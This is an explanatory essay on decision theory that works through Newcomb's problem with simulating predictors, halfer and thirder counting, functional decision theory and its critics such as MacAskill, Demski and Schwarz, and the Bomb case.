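The two formulas come from a dispute about how to count copies of oneself. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) illustrates the dispute with a predictor that flips a fair coin. On heads, the predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random, and on tails it simulates the player and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The predictor is right 75 per cent of the time. A person planning in advance would prefer to be a one-boxer, because one-boxers win $750,000 on average and two-boxers win $251,000.

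Someone facing the boxes could be the real player after heads, the real player after tails, or the simulation after tails. A halfer reasons that they were going to face the boxes at least once however the coin landed, so facing them is no evidence of how it landed. They keep the probability of tails at one half and divide it between the real player and the simulation. A thirder reasons that the three positions would occur equally often over many games, and gives each a probability of one third.

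| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Real player, heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Real player, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Simulation, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| What one-boxing adds under CDT | $249,250 | $332,667 |

The coin can be replaced with any probability c of simulation. The halfer then divides c equally between the real and simulated players, so s = c/2. The thirder expects 1 + c people per game, c of them simulated, so s = c/(1 + c).

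The same dispute arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they also wake her on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that makes her forget Monday. Halfers say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one half, and thirders say one third. Neal thinks the arguments for one third are conclusive. In one of them, Beauty can bet at each waking, winning $2 if the coin landed tails and losing $3 if it landed heads. If she thinks heads has a probability of one half, she will refuse. But accepting at every waking would gain her $4 after tails and lose her $3 after heads, an average profit of 50 cents per experiment.

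Neither way of counting gives comfortable answers in every case. Aaronson adapts an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an experimenter flips a coin and you then wake in a white hospital room. If the coin landed heads, she made a thousand copies of you and put them in identical white rooms. If it landed tails, she made none. Many people insist that the probability of heads is still one half, and find it absurd to favour heads by a thousand to one. But suppose that 999 of the thousand rooms are blue. Anyone who answered one half must now treat waking in a white room as overwhelming evidence of tails, which many people also find hard to accept.

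Newcomb's problem gives a more practical reason to combine CDT with the thirder's count. Judged in advance, a policy of one-boxing is worth $1,000,000c − $1,000 more than a policy of two-boxing, so it is better exactly when c exceeds 0.1 per cent, which is also the thirder's threshold. If c is 0.15 per cent, one-boxers do better by $500 on average, and a thirder who follows CDT takes one box. A halfer who follows CDT puts the probability of being the simulation at only 0.075 per cent, calculates that one-boxing loses about $249, and takes both. A halfer could answer that CDT was never meant to find the best policy in advance. However, the two counts lead to different choices only when c is between 0.1 and about 0.2 per cent, so most players don't need to settle the dispute about Sleeping Beauty.

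### Several unreliable simulations

Neal works out what players should do if they know that the predictor runs three imperfect simulations and forecasts the choice that most of them make. Suppose that the real player and all three simulations take one box with the same probability p, each using a separate random choice. The probability that at least two of the simulations take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

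and the real player's average winnings are $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − p).

Always taking one box yields exactly $1,000,000. The best value of p is slightly lower, about 0.99983, and yields eight cents more. If a single simulation takes both boxes, the other two outvote it and the million is still paid, while a real player who takes both collects an extra $1,000. Occasional two-boxing therefore gains about 17 cents on average and loses about eight from the risk that two simulations will do it in the same game. The gain is larger when the open box holds more. With $100,000 in it, the best p is about 0.983 and randomising adds about $843. Randomising doesn't help with only one simulation, because no others can outvote it.

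Players reach the same p by applying CDT from their own position. There are three simulations and one real player, so the probability of being simulated is three quarters. A simulated player's choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). One-boxing therefore gains

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

and this is zero at the best p. Neal adds that a player who considered a slightly higher or lower probability would have a reason to move back.

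| p, for the real player and all simulations | Real player's average winnings | What one-boxing adds under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | −$250 |
| 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 | $0 |
| 0.99 | $999,712 | $14,600 |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $374,750 |
| 0 | $1,000 | −$250 |

Neal concludes that the real and simulated players aren't one person who must make a single choice, because they do best when they can choose differently. This counts against Aaronson's 2005 post, which compares them to Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens, two names for one man.

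The last row is awkward for Neal's view that CDT gives the right answer. If you expect all the others to take two boxes, your vote as a simulation changes nothing, and one-boxing risks losing $1,000. Two-boxing is then as stable as the best policy, although it yields $1,000 instead of a million. Jessica Taylor described the general pattern in a 2016 post, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. The policy that is best in advance always passes CDT's test when players assign probabilities as thirders do, but worse policies can pass it too. So a causal decision theorist facing three simulations needs some other reason to expect the others to take one box. The problem doesn't arise with a single simulation, because that simulation's choice decides what goes in the box.

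### Would the simulation be conscious?

If the simulation has no experiences, a player who has experiences can conclude that they are the real player. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what those parts are made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a thinking person would itself be a thinking person.

John Searle's Chinese Room argument is a well-known attack on this view. Searle imagines someone who answers questions in Chinese by following a program's rules, without understanding the language, and concludes that a computer running the program wouldn't understand it either. Neal answers that the person and the room together form a system that does understand. He thinks the story seems persuasive because it ignores scale. A person would need at least a billion times the ordinary speed and memory to run such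 a program in their head, and nobody has good intuitions about what that person's head might contain.

A player who sides with Searle can regard the simulation as a "zombie", which behaves like a person but has no inner life. In that case, Neal would treat the predictor like one that relies on categories, and take both boxes. Oddly, though, an accurate simulation of this player also concludes "I am conscious, so I must be real" and takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. A causal decision theorist can accept this result, as they do with any other accurate predictor.

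Few people should be certain whether simulations are conscious. Suppose a player knows that the predictor simulates them, but thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that simulations are conscious. The probability that the player is the simulation is then between 1 and 2 per cent, depending on the method of counting, and CDT still recommends taking one box.

Neal also points out that, for artificial players, it isn't clear whether two computers running exactly the same program with exactly the same inputs produce two conscious beings or one. If they produce two, he asks whether a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors also produces two. A single being that existed in both runs would have no separate chance of being the simulation, because its one choice would determine both the prediction and the act. The puzzle matters less for human players, since a simulation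 of a person would almost certainly differ from the original in some details.

### Would it care about the real player?

A simulated player never spends any money, and the predictor will probably end the simulation soon after the choice. If you would not care about the real player's winnings when simulated, your choice matters to you only if you are real, and CDT recommends two boxes as usual. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that the argument may fail here. Aaronson includes concern for the real player in the setup of the problem, saying that the goal "by assumption" is to maximise what the real player earns.

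Neal finds it bizarre that a simulation would have no sympathy for someone with nearly identical thoughts, especially when it can't be sure that it isn't that person. He doubts that such indifference is coherent, because a person changes from minute to minute. Someone who cared only about themselves, and not about people who closely resemble them, would have no reason to care about their own future self.

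This last argument seems too strong. An egoist can care about their future self because that person will remember today's choices and live with the results, but the real player will never remember being the simulation. The assumption also seems to conflict with Neal's rules for Newcomb's problem, under which players don't care what other participants receive. To keep both the assumption and the rules, he has to regard the real player as closer to oneself than another participant would be.

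The argument works even if you care very little about the real player, however. Suppose that if you are the simulation, you value each dollar the real player gets as much as k dollars for yourself. If you are equally likely to be real or simulated, one-boxing is better when k exceeds 0.001, or a tenth of a cent per dollar. Neal pointed out in 2006 that someone who plans to give the winnings to charity has an even simpler reason to one-box, because the charity benefits equally whoever made the choice that filled the box.

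### Could the player tell, and is it still Newcomb's problem?

The simulation must include the room, the boxes and the player's own body, or the simulated player might notice that something was wrong. A predictor has a reason to get these details right. Suppose real players could detect some sign of reality that simulations lacked, and simulated players noticed its absence. A causal decision theorist would then take two boxes when the sign was present and one when it wasn't. After seeing the simulated player take one box, the predictor would fill the opaque box, and the real player would leave with $1,001,000. A predictor with many such players in its record could be nearly perfect only if its simulated players couldn't tell that they were simulated. If most past players never looked for a sign, the record is much weaker evidence that none exists.

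One of Aaronson's readers worried that a simulated player can't trust the boxes, since whoever runs the simulation could change the contents after the choice. Aaronson replied that this doesn't matter to a player who wants to increase the winnings in the real world, where boxes obey the usual physical laws. Neal mentions the more disturbing possibility that there is no real player and no money. He sets it aside, although he says it would be a major concern in reality. This possibility wouldn't reverse the recommendation, because the two choices are worth the same if no money exists.

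Some two-boxers will object that these cases aren't Newcomb's problem. Nozick stipulated that the choice has no influence on what the box holds, but a simulated player's choice does influence it. Neal himself requires players to know how the game works, including that the predictor filled the boxes before they began to deliberate, and he concedes that a player who might be simulated doesn't know this. But he argues that if such cases don't count as Newcomb's problem, no version with a nearly perfect predictor is possible.

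A two-boxer could instead stipulate that the player knows they are real, but this requires evidence that the predictor can't reproduce. Whatever convinces the real player, such as an official letter or a clear memory of arriving at the building, will also convince an accurate simulation. The stipulation is easy to satisfy with a category predictor, which doesn't simulate anyone, but with a simulator it conflicts with the detail in the simulation that was supposed to explain the predictor's accuracy.

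### Predictors that create nobody

The simulation argument applies only if the predictor creates someone who could wonder whether to take one box or both. A predictor can be accurate without doing this, for example by using a gene test or a table of past choices. Even a model that follows a player's reasoning may represent only the rule that determines the choice, and few functionalists would consider such a model a person.

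*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* tries to close this gap by arguing that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator. If the predictor couldn't predict some process in the player's head, the player could use that process to choose "at random" and make the forecast fail. This is close to Aaronson's argument from the camp counsellor, and the same reply applies, because the predictor needs to foresee only the ways players actually choose.

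Cooper and colleagues also suggest that players should perhaps identify with anything that acts exactly as they do, even if it is not a literal simulation. A player could then think that they might be the prediction itself. The coin-flipping predictor shows how to extend this to less accurate predictors. From the outside, a predictor with accuracy R for both choices looks just like one that simulates the player with probability 2R − 1 and otherwise flips a coin to decide whether to fill the box. An accuracy of 0.77, which Neal's predictor achieved with two groups of people, would correspond to a 54 per cent chance of simulation. If a player accepted this description of their situation, they would take one box under CDT, and Neal's case for taking two boxes against a category predictor would fail.

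Cooper and colleagues prove that a generalised form of thirding lets CDT accept the policy that is best in advance whenever the other choices depend smoothly enough on the player's own. They also prove that no reasonable set of beliefs about being a copy can do this in every case where the dependence has sudden jumps. But their standard for the best policy is evidential. They note that, leaving aside doubts about being a copy, CDT would still recommend committing to two boxes at any time after birth if the predictor read the player's DNA at birth.

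The mathematical equivalence also gives a player no reason to believe they might be the prediction. A lesion correlated with people's decisions could also be equivalent to an imaginary simulator, and a smoker who drew the same conclusion would give up a harmless pleasure to influence a disease they already either had or didn't have. When the simulation is real, the player has an ordinary reason for doubt, because two people are having the same thoughts and only one of them is in front of the real boxes. A player whose forecast came from a table of Scottish and English choices has no comparable reason to suspect they are an entry in the table.

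## Functional decision theory and the predictor's method

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends one-boxing even to a player who is certain that they are real and not a simulation, provided that the predictor worked out what the player's way of deciding would lead to. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presents the theory as a rival to both EDT and CDT. FDT's recommendation depends on the predictor's method, so it can differ between two predictors with identical track records.

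### Choosing an output instead of an act

FDT treats a person's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and outputs an act. A follower of CDT compares the effects of different physical acts, while a follower of FDT compares what would happen if the function gave different outputs. If a predictor computes the same function, its result also changes in that comparison.

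Subjunctive dependence is the relation between two events that both depend on the output of the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of calculators on opposite sides of the world, which will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other. If a scribe in Paris copies down what her calculator shows, her note depends on the answer causally as well as subjunctively, since the paper treats causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. But if her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in either way, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

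The two theories can be written with the "do" notation used earlier:

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[payoff | do(act = a)]

FDT: choose the output a with the highest E[payoff | do(output of the procedure = a)]

FDT's diagram of Newcomb's problem has the same shape as the common-cause diagram, with the output of the procedure in place of the player's earlier state:

```
output of the procedure ---> forecast ---> contents of the opaque box
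            |
            +---> choice
```

CDT changes only the choice. FDT changes the output at the top, and the forecast changes with it.

### One-boxing and smoking

The predictor in *Functional Decision Theory* is right 99 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that it builds some representation of the player, which could be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. The player then reasons as follows:

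1. If this procedure outputs "one box", I take one box, and the predictor has filled it with probability 0.99. That is worth $990,000.
2. If this procedure outputs "two boxes", I take both, and the predictor has filled the opaque box with probability 0.01. That is worth $11,000.
3. The first is better, so the procedure outputs "one box".

EDT gives the same values at R = 0.99, but the FDT player reaches them without treating the choice as evidence about the past or supposing that it influences the past. It also doesn't matter whether the predictor's model is conscious, or whether a simulated player would care about the real one. FDT therefore also covers predictors that don't create a simulated person, such as Omicron, which models only the rule that determines the choice, and the predictor that finds a short proof about a program.

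One objection is that a player who follows this argument can be 99 per cent sure that the million is there, and so might as well take the other $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that to evaluate two-boxing, the player must suppose that their decision procedure had a different output. The predictor would then probably have foreseen that output and left the box empty.

The smoking lesion gives the opposite result because the lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, people with the lesion love smoking and have a 99 per cent chance of fatal cancer, while people without it have a 1 per cent chance. Smoking is worth $1,000 and survival $1,000,000. Changing the output of the decision procedure changes whether the person smokes but not the probability that they have the lesion.

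The full calculation has a complication. The lesion changes what people like, so a person who doesn't know whether they have it doesn't know which desires are guiding them, or which function they are computing. For the function that goes with a love of smoking, the two outputs are worth:

Smoke: p($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p)X

Refrain: p($10,000) + (1 − p)X

Here X is what the person can expect if they don't have the lesion, in which case a different function determines what they do. Smoking is better by p × $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares still call the problem badly confused, because people are rarely so ignorant of their own desires, and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

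They also offer a simpler way to see the difference. A follower of CDT who could make binding promises would gladly promise, before the predictor examined them, to take one box, since the promise would help to put the million there. The same person would refuse to promise to give up smoking, since that wouldn't prevent cancer. The comparison is persuasive if the predictor examines how people decide. But if it looks only at nationality, promising to take one box would do no more to put the million there than promising to give up smoking would do to prevent cancer.

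A lesion might instead act on people's decision rules, as in Neal's story. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) analyses a similar case, in which a would-be assassin may have a lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. One person in five has the lesion. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, and not shooting is worth 0. In one version of the case, the lesion affects which built-in algorithm a person has, and either algorithm overrides FDT's advice with probability y. The lesion can't change FDT's output, because a function always gives the same output for the same inputs. Only the cases in which FDT is in control therefore matter to the choice. Shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 in those cases, or 2(1 − y) overall, so FDT recommends shooting, however strongly it is correlated with the lesion. The same reasoning would favour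 smoking in Neal's case.

### MacAskill's objection

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that a theory that depends so much on the predictor's method can't deliver what its supporters want. The argument is:

1. A predictor can do better than chance without running or representing the player's algorithm, and most ways of predicting are like this.
2. When a predictor uses such a method, FDT treats the match between forecast and choice as a mere statistical correlation.
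3. FDT ignores mere correlations, and so recommends what CDT recommends.
4. CDT recommends two-boxing.
5. So FDT recommends two-boxing in most Newcomb problems.

MacAskill adds that the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate FDT, and that this appeal never seemed to come from the predictor running a simulation.

Premise 1 counts possible methods, and that count is little evidence of which method a particular predictor is likely to use. If Neal is right that only a simulation could achieve an accuracy of 99.99 per cent, the premise fails for predictors that accurate. But the premise is hard to deny at accuracies of 60 or 80 per cent, and it may well hold at the 99 per cent in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, where they assume that the predictor has a model.

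FDT's defenders give Premise 2 some support. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a case in which 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this takes both boxes. But EDT gives the same recommendation as FDT here, and does so whenever players know both the predictor's method and their own group. The two theories differ when players don't know their group. Against Neal's two-group predictor, EDT recommends that such players take one box, while FDT apparently still recommends taking both.

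Another passage in the same paper suggests the opposite. In the paper's title problem, Death has predicted which city you will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. Death might have copied your reasoning or looked up the city in an appointment book. According to the paper, if the book is reliable, what it lists depends on your decision procedure, however Death made the prediction. Taken literally, this would make every reliable predictor subjunctively dependent on the player, and premise 2 would be false. But the eye-colour predictor is also reliable, at least about blue-eyed people.

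The two passages can perhaps be reconciled. Death's book is supposed to be right even about someone who reasons in an unusual way, whereas the eye-colour predictor would be wrong about a blue-eyed one-boxer. If that is the difference, a high hit rate doesn't establish subjunctive dependence, and the player needs evidence from unusual cases, such as the games with sealed arguments and obscure calculations described earlier.

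MacAskill's argument also concerns players who know the method. Someone who knows only the record can be unsure, and the general formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* averages over the possible structures of dependence. Let m be the probability that the forecast depends on the player's procedure, and suppose that such a forecast is right 99 per cent of the time. If it doesn't depend on the procedure, assume that one-boxing just loses $1,000. Under FDT, one-boxing is then worth

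$980,000m − $1,000

more than two-boxing. This is positive when m is above about 0.1 per cent. If the open box held $100,000, m would have to exceed 10.2 per cent. So with Nozick's amounts, FDT recommends two boxes only to players who are nearly certain that the predictor uses a crude method. MacAskill's conclusion is right about those players, but a typical story, which gives the record and leaves out the method, doesn't put anyone in that position.

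### Demski's replies

Abram Demski accepts part of the objection in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He agrees that FDT seems to two-box more often than one would like, and treats fixing this as a requirement for a better version. He also argues that two-boxing against a weak predictor may be correct.

He distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, in which the choice is evidence about the forecast, from functional ones, in which the forecast depends on the player's decision procedure. A problem can be functional without being evidential. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the player can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both full. A player who sees the million learns nothing more about it by choosing, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. FDT recommends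 leaving the $1,000. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate and the player always takes both boxes when the large one is empty, the policy of leaving the $1,000 when both are full has an expected value of $990,010 before the player sees the boxes, compared with $11,000 for the policy of always taking both.

Demski suggests that a predictor that relies on nationality presents the opposite kind of problem, in which the link between the player's choice and the prediction is evidential but not functional. FDT's defenders can then two-box consistently with their theory. Several commenters on the essay agreed, and one argued that a player should one-box only if the predictor uses features that the player's decision can control.

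This is consistent, but MacAskill points out a drawback. Many people one-box because one-boxers end up rich, which happens with Neal's category predictor as well as with a simulator. Their reason for one-boxing therefore doesn't support FDT if FDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor works. FDT can still appeal to people who reject both CDT's advice to two-box against a simulator and EDT's advice about the lesion.

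Demski's other reply is that a table of Scottish choices may depend partly on how one Scot reasons. Suppose 10 per cent of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this helps explain how they choose. If one of them had reasoned to a different choice, perhaps the others would have too. Demski concedes that a change of 10 per cent might not alter the prediction.

With Nozick's amounts, taking one box might be better even if the fairy-tale readers' choice is not very likely to decide the forecast. Suppose the predictor forecasts for every Scot whatever most Scots choose, and ten in every 100 Scots are fairy-tale readers, who all choose alike. If 45 of the other 90 take one box, the readers' choice decides the forecast. If only 20 do, it makes no difference. A player who considers every number from 0 to 90 equally likely should give the readers about one chance in nine of deciding the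 forecast. That chance at $1,000,000 is worth about $111,000, much more than the $1,000 in the open box.

So FDT could recommend one-boxing even against a predictor that uses a crude table of nationalities, if enough people share the player's reasoning. But it is hard to decide who shares it. Two readers of the same story may reach the same choice by different arguments, and someone in France who has never heard the story may use the same argument as the player.

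### Small changes in the mechanism

MacAskill argues that if FDT distinguishes predictors from lesions, its recommendations will jump implausibly at any boundary between them. In his first example, a physical state S tends to make people one-box and also tends to cause money to be in the box. FDT treats S as a lesion and recommends taking both boxes. In a second version, another agent looks at S and puts the money in whenever S indicates a one-boxer. MacAskill presumes that FDT's defenders will want to recommend one-boxing here because somebody is now making a prediction, and he finds it arbitrary that this should matter.

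They needn't accept that. One commenter replied that FDT's recommendation would change only if S itself depended on the player's decision. If S is a gene, it is the same whatever the player decides, and employing someone to read it doesn't change that. FDT then recommends taking both boxes either way.

MacAskill's second example, the series of processes that gradually turn into a full predictor, is more difficult. FDT's recommendation must switch somewhere in the series. Demski answers that every theory that compares expected values has such thresholds. An option worth 0.999 loses to one worth 1, and a tiny change can reverse the order. He adds that CDT's advice could also switch after a small adjustment to a coin that determines which of two causal structures the player faces. Another commenter gives the example of a guest choosing between two hotels, who eventually switches to the other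 hotel if one keeps raising its price slightly.

However, the two hotels are almost equally good at the point where the guest switches. The same is true of FDT's options if the probability of dependence, m, rises gradually along the series, because FDT's advice switches where $980,000 × m equals $1,000. But if dependence is all or nothing, and the player knows exactly which process the predictor uses, one tiny change turns a $1,000 loss from one-boxing into a $979,000 gain. MacAskill finds this jump implausible, and the hotel example doesn't address it.

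CDT's recommendation can also change suddenly. For example, tightening the catch on a trapdoor slightly might stop the choice from affecting the money. But an experimenter could detect this change by assigning choices at random and watching the box. It is less clear what anyone could observe at the point where a process began to compute the player's decision. FDT's defenders can avoid a sudden change by allowing dependence to come in degrees, but this requires a measure of how similar two procedures are. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that no full theory of this exists.

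### Supposing that a function had a different output

The larger gap in FDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, also called counterpossibles, which are claims about what would be true if something logically impossible were true. A player whose procedure outputs "one box" has to ask what would have happened if the same procedure, with the same inputs, had output "two boxes". That output is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their calculations start from a diagram that already shows what depends on what.

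The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that mathematicians often suppose something false to derive a contradiction from it. In classical logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, it would be true that two-boxing would have led to an empty box, and also that it would have led to a million, or to a box containing a round square. The player's probabilities would also become incoherent, because the player would remain certain of arithmetic while accepting something that arithmetic rules out.

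Schwarz asks whether, when we suppose that FDT had a different output in one problem, we can hold fixed its outputs in other problems. The answer matters for MacAskill's predictor, which knows only how the player has acted before. If the earlier outputs stay fixed, so does the forecast, and FDT recommends taking two boxes. If a player who decided differently here would also have decided differently in the past, the forecast might change, and FDT might recommend taking one box. FDT's definition alone does not determine which supposition is right.

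Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with an ordinary one, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Kocurek develops a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "My decision algorithm" can mean either the particular function I in fact use or whatever function I use. On the second reading, I can coherently suppose that my algorithm had a different output, because I might have used a different algorithm. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks this reading still gives FDT's usual answers about Newcomb's problem and the lesion.

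An agent then needs the impossible supposition only if it is certain which function it uses and would remain certain whatever the function's output. Few people know their own decision-making that well, but an artificial agent with access to its own source code might, and Kocurek notes that researchers developed FDT partly with such agents in mind.

The choice of reading affects MacAskill's examples differently.

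| What the predictor uses | If only the output in this problem changes | If the player had a different algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A simulation of the player | The forecast changes | The forecast changes |
| The player's past choices | The forecast probably stays the same | The forecast may change |
| The player's nationality | The forecast stays the same, unless other people's reasoning changes too | The forecast stays the same |

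Kocurek offers an answer to the worry about probabilities for agents that can't avoid impossible suppositions. We can distinguish what "not" and "and" mean in the thinking of an agent who entertains a contradiction from what they mean in our description of that thinking. The agent's suppositions may then be contradictory while the probabilities in our description remain coherent. This leaves open which alternative meanings an agent should consider, and so how much of the world should change with the output. Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved but hasn't been yet.

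Demski had argued that CDT must eventually face the same difficulty, because physics is mathematics and so physical counterfactuals are mathematical ones. Another commenter objected that physicists can define a causal counterfactual by changing the state of a system and letting it run under the same laws. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. FDT's need for an account of logical counterfactuals therefore seems a real disadvantage, though it may not be permanent.

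### A version that tests for a match

In 2026, one critic argued that FDT gives no definite advice even in the standard problem unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the player's algorithm, since there is no fact about how a merely similar algorithm would change. The critic considered filling this gap with ordinary statistical evidence, but statistics alone would lead FDT to advise against smoking in the lesion case, which is the result it was supposed to avoid. Just as a player could ask how much money to expect on learning that their algorithm one-boxes, a person who might have the lesion could ask how healthy to expect to be on learning that their algorithm refrains from smoking, and would then refrain.

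A defender replied in July 2026 with a "pragmatic" version of FDT, which does without a theory of logical counterfactuals. The agent follows four steps:

1. Work out what CDT recommends and how much it is worth.
2. Look for processes elsewhere in the world that match the agent's own decision procedure, apart from differences in how they label inputs and outputs.
3. For each likely match, find the policy that would be best if the match held, and weight its value by the probability that it does.
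4. Adopt the best such policy if it is worth more than CDT's recommendation. Otherwise follow CDT.

The evidence for a match is the kind engineers get by comparing two programs' code, or by running both on many inputs and searching for one on which they differ. The proposal also calls for randomised trials of any predictor said to have a great record, to find out whether its predictions track decisions or only some superficial correlate of them. A track record can't replace such a trial, however good it is. Even if a gene variant predicts choices with 99.9 per cent accuracy, that doesn't show that the gene varies with the decision, so the agent takes both boxes.

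On this view, there are more of MacAskill's jumps than he thought. The agent takes two boxes against a predictor that uses nationality, and usually against a shrewd human judge, but one against a simulator. An agent that can tell whether it is in the simulation would take one box there and two in reality. The proposal also conflicts with Demski's view of the Scots. A Scot who takes one box because other followers of FDT do so is treating the predictor as cleverer than it is, and would do better to take both while the table still favours Scots.

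The pragmatic version makes FDT much easier to apply and ties the decision to evidence that a player could collect. It works less well as a replacement for the missing theory, because in step 3 the agent still has to evaluate policies it won't adopt by assuming that the matching process would have changed with them. Tests on other inputs can make that assumption reasonable, but they can't show what would have happened if both processes had given a different output for the same input. That may not matter for most practical purposes, since people reason about programs this way every day.

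### Bomb

MacAskill also describes a case, Bomb, in which relying on a predictor's excellent reputation looks disastrous. A player must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will slowly burn the player to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the player and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right. The player is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

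CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends Left, because if the player's procedure output "Left", the simulation would have done the same and there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which people who are certain what situation they are in and what each act will bring should take the act with the best result.

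In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski replies that the policy of taking Left saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion. He argues that complaining about the exception is like a gambler complaining that a bet at excellent odds was irrational because it lost. The comparison is imperfect because this player can still take Right, while a gambler can't withdraw a bet after the dice have landed.

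A player who takes Left has seen the predictor fail, and should ask what her reputation was based on. Supporting the error rate she is reputed to have from a track record alone would take about three trillion trillion forecasts without a mistake. Eight billion people each playing once a second would need about 12 million years to produce that many. Suppose the player had allowed one chance in a billion that the predictor errs once in 100 forecasts. The failure is then ten trillion times more likely to have come from a predictor with that error rate than from one who deserves her reputation.

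That doesn't by itself stop FDT from recommending the box with the bomb, because FDT evaluates the policy as it stood before the note appeared. For a player who would pay $10 million to avoid this death, taking Left is the better policy, judged in advance, as long as the chance of an error is below one in 100,000. About 300,000 faultless forecasts would support an error rate that low. If the predictor erred once in 100 times, the policy would carry an expected loss of $100,000 to save $100, and FDT would recommend Right. The example's error rate of one in a trillion trillion is far lower than it has to be for FDT to recommend Left.

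The relevant forecasts must also be about people who see a bomb. One commenter asked what the simulated player saw, and there are two main possibilities:

- **The simulation saw no bomb in Left.** It would have taken Left, as anybody would, so the predictor should have left that box empty. A bomb there shows that something went wrong. The simulation never tested what the player does on seeing a bomb, so FDT recommends Right, as the other theories do.
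- **The simulation saw the bomb and the note.** What the player does on seeing them then determines the prediction, and FDT recommends Left. The commenter, who used a close relative of FDT, noted that this assumes the player cares about the real person's fate even if simulated. A player who cares only about themselves would take Right, because a simulated choice costs them nothing and a real one could kill them.

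MacAskill's conclusion therefore requires the second possibility, in which the predictor shows the simulation a note reporting a prediction she hasn't yet made. The defender who proposed the pragmatic version compared this to ransomware. An attacker locks a company's data only if he predicts that the company will pay to get it back. A company that never pays is a poor target, but it loses its data if an attacker misjudges it. Critics say the company should pay once it has been attacked, while defenders look at its policy of never paying, which usually prevents attacks. A real company also has a more ordinary reason to refuse, since other attackers may be watching. MacAskill removed that reason by leaving his player alone in the universe.
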